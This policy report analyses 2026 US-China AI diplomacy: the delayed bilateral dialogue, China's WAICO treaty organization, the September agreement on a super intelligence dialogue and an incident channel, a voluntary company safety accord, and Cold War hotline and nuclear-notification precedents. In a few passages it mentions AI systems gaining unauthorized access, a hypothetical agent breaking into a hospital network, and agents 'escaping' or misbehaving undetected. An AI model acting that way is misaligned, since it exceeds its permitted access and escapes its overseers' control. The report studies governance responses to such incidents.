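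The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, was less guarded. In an essay of 13 May, it cited Mythos as evidence that AI risks had become a worldwide issue, and warned that a loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial emergencies. It argued that only China and the United States could lead other countries toward an effective governance framework, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. CICIR set no detailed terms for the talks but expected them to lead to something much larger, whereas the White House wanted talks with China partly because they did not involve a worldwide framework. Cai might also disagree with CICIR, since she does not want a few powerful countries to run AI governance as a "closed club".

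The practical proposals overlapped despite the political differences. Singer, Xiao and Cai all wanted the two countries to compare testing methods, and Singer and Cai both set limits on what to share. Most of the disagreement was about issues surrounding the talks, especially sanctions, open models and who else should have a say.

### Why four to eight weeks became four months

Bessent's timetable, which Beijing never confirmed, would have put the first meeting between mid-June and early July. On 21 July, preparations were still at an initial stage, and Chinese officials expected to spend another month deciding which ministries and people to send, according to *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (Chen, 2026). The simplest explanation for the delay is that the leaders agreed to talk before anyone had worked out the subject, participants or place.

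China had to choose whom to send, because its AI policy is spread across several ministries and Bessent's usual counterpart, He Lifeng, deals with the economy. Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that as late as September, Beijing was also considering Ding Xuexiang, a more senior official who coordinates technology policy. One of Chen's sources said in July that China wanted technical discussions rather than political ones. In 2024, the Americans had complained that the Chinese were focused on politics rather than technical issues.

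Washington was not ready either. Mueller reported that the government's dispute with Anthropic over the June restrictions on the company's newest models could delay the new executive order on model reviews. In early September the government still had not released the criteria for those reviews, so American officials would have struggled to explain their system to the Chinese.

Relations also worsened over the summer. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones, and Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable to help make it. Bessent, who was supposed to lead the talks, suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude after a Chinese government database listed a security flaw in it. People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) had already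 complained in June that American companies and politicians were smearing China's AI industry despite the agreement to talk.

The quarrel may have slowed the preparations but did not stop them. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, was quietly sounding out Chinese officials on American proposals. At a G20 meeting in the United States at the start of September, China signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed text that discourages governments from writing AI-specific rules. Triolo's warning that accusations would damage the talks therefore proved only partly right, although Washington had threatened sanctions without imposing them.

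Xi's visit to Washington, planned for 24 September, gave both sides a deadline. Chen's sources said Chinese officials saw the AI talks as a major result for that summit, which gave them little reason to hold the first meeting in June and have nothing new to announce in September. By then the American agenda had grown. Washington wanted to discuss distillation and the monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks, and it wanted AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about attacks. Analysts expected Beijing to ask about Mythos, how Washington would control the release of future models, and possible American restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 4 September the Treasury still said only that the two sides "may meet in October".

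## China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, while Chinese officials were still deciding whom to send to the AI talks with Washington, representatives of 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Three weeks earlier, the State Department had attacked the organization as part of the "myth of AI global governance". Judging by how Chinese officials describe it, though, WAICO will mostly run training and help countries find technology, and its members will take on few duties.

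### From an initiative to a treaty

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in Belt and Road, China's program for financing infrastructure abroad. The text, which China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission, gives development and security equal weight. It asks developers to keep AI under human control and governments to test systems according to their risk. It also opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that stop other countries from developing AI. This criticism was evidently aimed at the United States, which had tightened its chip controls the day before, though Xi did not name it.

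The initiative called for talks within the UN framework on a new institution to govern AI. China then worked through the UN for a time. In July 2024, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills.

In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Chinese Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point plan at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. He proposed WAICO in the same speech (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The plan covered infrastructure, standards and safety. On safety, it suggested risk testing and sharing information about threats. Xi took the WAICO proposal to APEC leaders in South Korea on 1 November 2025 (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The United States skipped that meeting (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer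 of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

Xi declared the organization established when he opened the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026. Representatives of 102 countries and international organizations attended, and Shanghai's vice-mayor called the conference China's first high-level diplomatic event on AI, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

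The announcement was somewhat early, because governments still had to ratify the treaty. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, Beijing Daily reported, and the foreign ministry said no country had ratified it earlier. Russia's government accepted the treaty on 18 November, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Between those dates, a Chinese spokesman was still promising to get the organization working, so for now WAICO has a treaty and a list of members but no track record.

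### Members, organs and powers

Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Of the 37 members in August, 16 were in Asia and 13 in Africa, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, which represents European standards bodies in China. SESEC adds that most members have limited technology of their own. By November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, Xinhua reported. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia are among the largest members.

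Neither the United States nor any other G7 country joined. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) describes the founders as countries of the Global South, which is roughly right except for Russia, Belarus and Serbia. India's absence hurts Beijing more than the United States' absence does, because India is the most populous developing country and often speaks for the others. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* presents India's decision not to join as a strategic choice between rival AI camps.

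Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain partnership, at the end of June and signed China's WAICO treaty three weeks later. Its president told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution. Chinese officials say that members remain free to cooperate with anyone else, and at least one government has already relied on that.

Xinhua reported in Chinese on 19 July that the treaty has provisions on organs, decision-making and membership, but did not describe the organs or explain how members will vote. If each country has one vote, China could be outvoted, as it sometimes is in the IAEA. If China has a veto or votes are weighted by funding, the promise of "sovereign equality" would mean much less.

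The same report describes three tasks for WAICO. The priority is to help developing countries build AI skills through training, joint research and policy exchanges. WAICO will also match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and encourage shared open-source projects. Its third task is to support the UN's role and promote fair global governance of AI.

None of these tasks involves inspecting a laboratory, licensing a model or punishing a government. The report calls WAICO a platform for exchange and cooperation that will not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. That wording allows necessary constraints, but no official has named one. WAICO therefore probably cannot enforce rules, and any rules it writes will probably bind only members that accept them.

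| | WAICO | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | Shanghai | Vienna |
| Members | 38 signatories | About 180 |
| Help for members | Training, technology, joint projects | Nuclear medicine, farming, power |
| Inspectors | None announced | Yes |
| Link to the UN | Independent; plans to explore cooperation | Independent; reports to the UN |

If WAICO gains any power, it will probably be through technical standards. One of its main functions is to make members' standards more consistent, according to the Russian news agency Prime. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, uses the stronger word "harmonizing". A standard is voluntary until a government writes it into law or into the terms of a public contract, and a ministry with few AI specialists may well copy one that comes with training and software. World Trade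 Organization rules could add some pressure, because they direct governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards. But other countries would first have to accept WAICO's standards as relevant international standards, which seems a long way off.

### Beside the UN, not inside it

China told the Americans in Geneva in 2024 that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. Two years later it founded WAICO, which is not part of the UN. The treaty makes WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which summarizes the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape technology governance outside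 the UN system.

UN Secretary-General Guterres does not seem to object to WAICO. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. His support helps Beijing argue that WAICO adds to the UN's work, but it does not give the organization a mandate from the UN's members.

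Beijing has not explained why it stopped short of a UN agency. One likely reason is speed, since a founding country can begin with willing members and put the headquarters in one of its own cities. The UN's own arrangements are also limited. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in July 2026 and has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, as Tanner and colleagues note. The Dialogue hosts talks between governments but does not provide training or technology.

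### What Beijing says it wants

Xi presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South", a claim that has some independent support in the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN collected before the Global Dialogue. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. By starting with training and access, WAICO is offering what many governments asked for, even if safety researchers would have chosen differently.

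According to the UN's scientific panel, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for everyone else. This imbalance is a good reason to give other countries a voice. But China has the second-largest share, though its officials tend to speak as if it stood with the countries that have almost nothing.

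Open-weight models are central to China's offer because they are the easiest thing for it to share. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes how Chinese developers lack leading chips for training, running and safety-testing their models, so Beijing has little computing power to give away, while sharing a published model costs nothing extra. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. If all of those places went to WAICO's other members, each would get about 27 a year, which might be enough to staff a small government office but would not be enough to build an industry.

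All of this reflects opposition to export controls. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarizes Chinese commentary that contrasts an open path centered on WAICO with an American one centered on controls. China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026) takes its title from Xi's remark that AI should be a symphony of cooperation, not one country's solo performance. WAICO cannot make Washington sell chips, but it can bring together governments that also object to the controls, which would help China in votes elsewhere.

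### The case that WAICO serves China first

Critics expect WAICO to spread Chinese products and rules. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road program and says it is unclear whether members will get real pluralism or end up adopting Chinese-led standards.

China and Russia are open about their commercial interests in WAICO. The Shanghai conference was also a trade fair, with about $3 billion in intended purchases, a quarter more than the year before. China's state planning agency used the conference to publish a collection of successful AI projects in more than 20 countries. WAICO's second task includes promoting "AI Plus", the name of Beijing's policy for using AI throughout the Chinese economy. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said that membership would help to sell Russian technology abroad.

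Like China, the United States promotes its own AI exports and standards, which it does through Pax Silica. A poor country can still benefit from a program that serves its sponsor, and its dependence on that sponsor will vary with what it adopts. A health ministry that downloads an open-weight model can keep running it whatever Beijing later decides, but one that rents Chinese cloud services could lose access. Larger members such as Brazil and Indonesia can bargain over such terms, but Togo and Dominica will find it much harder.

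The worry about rules is more serious than the worry about sales, and Chinese commentators have the same worry about Washington. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, accused the United States of using its talks with Beijing to push worldwide AI rules that would keep other countries permanently behind, and thought China wanted only a fairer voice. An American official could make the same accusation against China over WAICO, and neither accusation is easy to test until WAICO publishes its voting rules.

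### Words and conduct

China's record on openness is good so far, since most Chinese developers still publish their models' weights. However, the Chinese government has discussed limiting foreign access to the country's best models. It may have good reasons, like those Anthropic had for holding back Mythos, but a limit would leave WAICO's members with older models while China kept the newest, much as American controls leave China with older chips. Beijing could exempt members, but WAICO would then be offering access in exchange for membership. Either policy would be hard to reconcile with the 2023 initiative.

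China also restricts exports when that suits it. In 2025 it tightened controls on rare earths, which the electronics industry needs, while condemning American controls on chips. Beijing would call the rare earth controls retaliation, and the timing partly supports that, but the 2023 text contains no exception for retaliation.

China has been more cautious about binding rules than its speeches suggest. It did not join the leaders' appeal for binding safety measures, but it signed the Carolina Principles, which oppose AI-specific rules. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization fits this pattern because it promises not to constrain anyone. Washington and Beijing publicly disagree about who should host the world's discussion of AI, but so far neither has offered to let an outside body limit its own developers.

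### Whether either would join the other's body

China has joined AI forums that it did not lead. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, it sent a vice minister and several academics to the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023, signed the resulting declaration and took part in later summits. It has since set up CnAISDA, a counterpart to the Western safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes CnAISDA as a coalition of existing Chinese institutions, meant largely to represent the country abroad, and sees it as a sign that China is willing to discuss frontier AI outside the UN. CnAISDA did not appear equipped to test frontier models itself.

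China could therefore probably join a network of testing institutes like the one OpenAI suggested, if it were invited. It would find it hard to join a body that Washington formally led. Xi's objection to solo performances would apply directly, and Chinese officials could hardly tell WAICO's members that every country deserves an equal voice and then accept American leadership. This is an inference from China's general position, not from a response to OpenAI's proposal. A rotating chair or a neutral seat might make such a body acceptable to China.

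Nothing in the official descriptions of WAICO would prevent the United States from joining. Membership is open to all sovereign states, according to PolicyCN, and China's foreign ministry says it welcomes more members. The duties look light enough for even an administration opposed to regulation to accept. But American officials object to who founded WAICO and what it might become, and they have rejected it by name. Joining would also normally require approval from Congress, where some members distrust even talks with Beijing.

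The closest precedent for WAICO is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in 2015. The Obama administration, which was much friendlier to international bodies than Trump's, declined to join and urged its allies to stay out. Britain joined anyway, followed by Germany, France and Italy, and their membership helped make the bank a fairly conventional lender. India became its second-largest shareholder. None of these countries has joined WAICO, so if the United States joined, it would have few of its usual partners to vote with.

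## The September 2026 agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel

During the summer of 2026, China was building an organization that the United States had rejected by name, but Chinese officials were also preparing a much smaller arrangement with Washington. American and Chinese negotiators met in Manhattan on Sunday, 20 September, four days before Xi's talks at the White House. Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed that the two governments warn each other about serious AI incidents. By the next weekend, both governments had announced a channel for such incidents, and Trump had told reporters that he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI.

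### The Manhattan talks

Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang. The bank JPMorgan lent them space at its headquarters because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of midtown (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The bank took no part in the talks. Lower-level teams continued into Monday.

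All four negotiators deal mainly with finance and trade. After the Geneva talks, Americans complained that Beijing had sent diplomats instead of technical people, but this time Washington did not put technical people in charge either.

Under Bessent's proposal, each side would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He told reporters it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. He presented the idea as a means of communication, not anything like a treaty.

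In May he had announced a different plan, a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. To write that protocol, the two governments would have had to agree on what good practice is, and probably on what to do about open-weight models. They can warn each other about accidents without settling either question, so the new plan was easier to agree on. But it would do much less to keep a dangerous model away from criminals, since a warning comes only after something has gone wrong.

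Greer said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment. The Americans had also refused to negotiate over chips in 2024, but the Chinese delegation raised them anyway. Greer announced that the Board of Trade, one of the two bodies agreed on in May, was now operating, but it handles tariff cuts on goods that neither government considers strategic. So Beijing still had no forum to negotiate over the chip export controls, its main complaint about American AI policy.

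China did not respond publicly to Bessent's proposal. Li said the talks had been "not bad" and confirmed that they had included AI. The official account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" and did not address notification. The two sides agreed to meet again about AI but set no date, place or format.

The silence probably did not mean that Beijing opposed the idea. Chinese officials saw AI as a major result for the summit, according to the sources Chen had quoted earlier that month, so they had good reason to save any announcement for Xi. He Lifeng may also have lacked the authority to accept a new American proposal on the day he heard it.

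### Xi's visit

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September and held talks with Trump on the morning of the 24th. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi told Trump that their countries might compete in AI but could cooperate even more. He said they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which sounds like a polite objection to export controls. Xi also said that AI must stay under human control, and that the two sides could continue their dialogue, exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and work together to prevent misuse. The results that the two governments published over the next two days used nearly the same phrase about risks and benefits, so officials had probably agreed on it before the talks.

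What Trump told Xi is less certain. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported him as saying that AI concerns the future of humanity, and that the United States and China should continue their dialogue and strengthen cooperation on AI. Sputnik's report closely follows the Chinese account of Xi's remarks, so its version of Trump's remarks may also reflect how Beijing wanted them presented. Webindia123's *Trump says Xi agreed to his "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI* (2026) reports that on Friday Trump called the meeting very productive and said that he and Xi had discussed AI cooperation.

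Some American lawmakers and experts were disappointed that the summit ended without a breakthrough on AI. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, describes criticism of a "squandered opportunity" spreading through Washington before the White House announced the channel. The White House posted its fact sheet shortly before midnight on Friday, and Beijing confirmed the dialogue and the channel about six hours later in a news flash, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Bessent had been working on the channel since at least the previous weekend, so the White House probably didn't put it together just to answer its critics, despite the late hour of the announcement.

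### The two texts side by side

The White House and China's cabinet, the State Council, used almost the same three sentences. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions.

| | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
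| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" in place of "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agreement to say "super intelligence" | Yes | Not mentioned |
| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who runs the channel | Not stated | Not stated |
| How soon a warning must come | Not stated | Not stated |

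The two governments' descriptions of the talks now match, which is an advance on earlier rounds. In May the White House left the AI talks out of its fact sheet, and in 2023 only Washington tied them to risk. The September wording covers both risks and benefits, so each government can raise its priorities without going off topic.

Neither government gave AI much prominence, though. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the full Chinese list, puts AI seventh, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo.

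Both governments refer to the "next" exchange of a dialogue they had only just agreed to establish, presumably because they were counting the Manhattan talks as the first. If so, the SI Dialogue began as one subject in a trade negotiation. Neither government has said whether the same officials will continue to lead it.

The American and Chinese versions differ slightly on the date of the meeting. The American "by November" would allow a meeting in October, which the Treasury had said in early September was possible. Sputnik's Chinese translation of the American text puts the meeting before November. China's version allows only November, when Trump was due in Shenzhen.

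The difference over what to call the technology could matter more. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence", but the Chinese list does not include this. When reporters asked, China's foreign ministry said that it "respects" and "attaches importance" to the American change of wording, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). In the same statement, the ministry still called the technology artificial intelligence. The claim that Xi agreed to the new term therefore rests on statements by Trump and the White House.

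For now, an SI incident and an AI incident are the same. But if Congress adopted a narrower legal definition of super intelligence, such as one limited to the most capable systems, the two governments' promises of a channel would cover different sets of incidents. They could easily fix this by agreeing on a shared definition, which they need anyway.

Neither government defined an incident. Stan (2026) noted this about the American text in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz added that it was unclear what kind of notice each side would give. Neither text includes even Bessent's threshold, a threat to national security. Neither government named an office to send or receive warnings or set a date for the channel to open.

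The texts also contain no promise to use the channel. Bessent had proposed that each side notify the other, but the governments agreed only to "establish" a means of communication. For example, if an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital network, Washington could stay silent under the published wording, whereas Bessent's proposal would require it to tell Beijing if the break-in was serious enough. The two governments may have agreed on more in private, and they could still add a duty to notify when they work out how the channel will operate.

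The summit produced two other results relevant to the channel. China's announcement includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If an AI accident looked like an attack, military officers might be among the first to respond, so a working line between the two militaries could be as useful as the AI channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the leaders also extended their trade truce by two months. The truce had been due to end on 10 November, so a tariff dispute could have arisen in the same month as the next AI exchange.

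### What Trump said in the same days

Before the visit, Trump was dismissive of AI risk but did not rule out all safeguards. In Ireland on the weekend of 12–13 September, he said "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that", but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. He added that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). Amodei had called for slower development the day before. Trump gave his "globalist scheme" speech at the UN nine days after his remarks in Ireland.

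Trump spoke to reporters as he left the White House on Saturday, 26 September, hours after it had announced the dialogue and the channel. He said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared warnings about AI to what he considers earlier hoaxes, including climate change and the investigation into his 2016 campaign's links with Russia. Reuters' *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that he and Xi had "a big talk on SI" and also that "We didn't spend that much time talking about it". He said of working with China, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot", and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

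Trump also said that "they" want to "stop our progress" because of the large American lead over China, but it is unclear whom he meant. In the Reuters version, "they" seems to mean the Chinese. In Al Jazeera's longer quotation, the sentence follows his complaint about people who want to put on brakes, so he was more likely talking about critics of the AI industry. If so, he was not accusing Xi of using the new dialogue to slow America down.

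On Tuesday, 29 September, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals. He said the United States already works with Xi's government "in so many ways", according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Trump has also pointed to the Justice Department as an existing guardrail. Prosecutors can punish an American company after an accident, but prosecution doesn't give a foreign government the warning it needs during one.

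His position hurt him politically at home. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development. Senators from both parties had been working on AI legislation, but the effort had stalled. Ted Cruz, one of the Republicans involved, hoped to resume it after the November elections.

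### The accord with six companies

Later that Tuesday, Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with the leaders of six American companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Each company is to adopt safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The outside auditor checks whether the controls work, and a board committee reviews the internal and external auditors' findings.

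The accord also covers protections against unauthorized access by AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had reported accidents of this kind over the summer.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he planned to name about ten people to watch over the effort. The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

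An outside audit has some value even without a legal duty behind it, because directors who ignore a bad report will struggle to justify that if an accident follows. But a company that dropped out would apparently risk only embarrassment. The order Trump signed in June similarly asks, but does not require, developers to submit their most capable models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

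The agreement fits what American officials had wanted from China. Before the Manhattan talks, they had hoped that AI companies in both countries would police themselves and share information about attacks. Trump now had a promise of self-policing from American companies, though China had announced nothing similar for its own. The American promise doesn't include information sharing either. None of its four steps requires companies to tell the government about an accident, and the US government can warn China only about accidents it knows of.

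### Whether the words and the agreement conflict

Trump's public words over these ten days can be read as contradicting his government's diplomacy. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) supports this reading, since its full headline contrasts his refusal with the progress made at the summit. If Sputnik's account is right, Trump told Xi on Thursday that their countries should strengthen cooperation on AI, but by the next Tuesday he did not want to work with Xi on governing it.

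The clearest disagreement is between Trump and Bessent. On 20 September, Bessent wanted more "transparency" between the two leading AI powers, and six days later Trump said that a leader does not "open it up". Bessent had said in May that the American lead made talks possible, while Trump gave that lead as his reason to keep apart.

The other reading is that a government can agree to warn a rival about accidents and still refuse to accept rules. Kratsios took this position in a post on X that Stan quotes. He wrote that the United States was "committed to diplomacy and dialogue on super intelligence", then warned about a drift toward global governance.

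The terms of the agreement support this reading. They do not limit what companies may build, create any new authority, or change export controls. Trump objected to slowing AI development, to merging the two countries' AI programs, and to governing AI together with Xi. Nobody is known to have proposed either of the first two in Manhattan, so he was mostly refusing things that were not on offer there. His stated reason, harm to American companies, is also a weak argument against a warning system, because telling Beijing that an AI agent has escaped does not make an American product worse.

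Three days after ruling out brakes, Trump signed an accord with the companies that provides for audits and leaves room for later regulation. He evidently thought he had ruled out only compulsory safety measures that might slow the industry.

The incident channel is comparable to military crisis communications. Both governments want to improve those, and nobody takes this to mean that either will accept limits on its weapons. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stable relations last. On this view, the channel is mainly a way to manage a rivalry that both sides expect to continue.

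The evidence better supports the view that the agreement is compatible with Trump's public position than the view that he says one thing to Xi and another to the public. The second view depends heavily on a single account, probably from the Chinese side, of what he said to Xi. The White House also published the agreement in a fact sheet with Trump's name in the title, and neither he nor his officials withdrew it after his remarks.

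Still, the clash over openness could cause trouble in practice. A bare warning that an AI agent is loose reveals very little, but a useful one might have to explain which weakness the agent exploited and how to stop it. Sharing those details begins to look like opening up to a rival. An American official deciding whether to send them to Beijing would remember the president's remarks against doing so, and might send less or wait longer.

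Trump's words also suggest a limit on how far the SI Dialogue can go. Officials can exchange views on risks without integrating anything, but if they compared how each country tests its models and then agreed on which tests are good enough, they would come close to the joint governance of AI that he rejected on 29 September.

On 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Beijing was willing to keep talking to Washington through the AI dialogue. In the same answer, he called for a fair system of global AI governance with the UN in a central role, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. Beijing thus presents the talks as one part of its work on AI governance, alongside the UN, while Kratsios insists that the talks must never lead to global governance. Both governments can accept a three-sentence text despite this difference, but they may find it harder to agree on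 an agenda.

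## How an AI incident channel could work

In September 2026, Washington and Beijing promised each other a channel for AI incidents but did not announce how it would operate. A week later, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the warning system as something the US was about to propose. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

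Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that nobody enforces or verifies. Such measures make rivals less secretive toward each other, which lowers the risk that an accident escalates. CNAS (2021) suggested similar measures for military AI.

Setting up a line between the two capitals is easier than making sure warnings are sent and acted on. Before a warning can be sent, someone, usually inside a company, has to notice the incident and tell the government, and an official has to decide that the other country should know. After it arrives, someone has to read it, believe it and act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that an agreement between leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can set thresholds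 and authorize a response.

### Four precedents

**The Moscow-Washington hotline, 1963.** During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his messages home by commercial telegraph. He later recalled praying that the messenger who collected them would not stop to chat with a girl on the way (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). According to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), the hotline resulted from a US working paper of December 1962 on war through accident, miscalculation or failed communication.

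The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum in June 1963 that set up a teleprinter link with a backup radio circuit. Each side wrote in its own language and promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but neither had to send any. The leaders used the link during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty during the 1967 war, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the US aircraft flying toward the ship were only going to investigate. A notice about an AI accident would similarly explain an alarming event before the other side drew its own conclusion.

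A separate 1971 agreement supplements the hotline by requiring each government to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could lead to war. Ruhl wants an AI version of this agreement and suggests it could also cover major training runs and new military AI systems. The White House would probably resist the part about training runs, because it would have to tell Beijing what American companies were working on.

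American and Soviet warships used to shadow each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at its ships. Each navy had to announce dangerous exercises several days in advance and report collisions through naval attachés. Officers from both navies met every year to go over what had gone wrong. Dangerous encounters became much rarer, and the meetings continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

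Ruhl notes that a US commission on AI and national security has suggested an agreement for autonomous systems similar to the 1972 one. It would need rules of conduct as well as a communication line, because the 1972 agreement worked largely through such rules, and the September texts contain none. The 1972 agreement also relied on naval officers, who shared a profession and an interest in their own safety. American and Chinese AI specialists could develop a similar relationship, but only if the same people kept meeting.

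The United States and China have had a weaker naval arrangement since 1998, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provides for consultations. Godek and Elmgren use it as their model in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* because it shows that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. But Beijing canceled the agreement's meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan.

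After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government told its neighbors nothing for almost three days, until radiation alarms at a Swedish power plant forced it to disclose the accident. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country to notify others when an accident releases radioactive material that may cross a border and affect their safety. The country must immediately give the time, place and nature of the accident, either directly or through the IAEA, and then send updates on the cause, the weather and the protective steps it has taken. Each member names a contact point available around the clock.

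The United States and China both belong to the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, so Beijing has already accepted a binding duty to report one kind of technological accident to its rivals. But that duty is hard to enforce. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no government sent a notification. Other countries could at least detect the ruthenium themselves, but they would have no comparable way to detect an AI system misbehaving inside its developer's data center.

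Washington and Beijing agreed on a leaders' hotline in 1998 and on a telephone link between their defense ministries in 2008. They added video in 2015. The defense link is slow by design because callers must give 48 hours' notice, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh.

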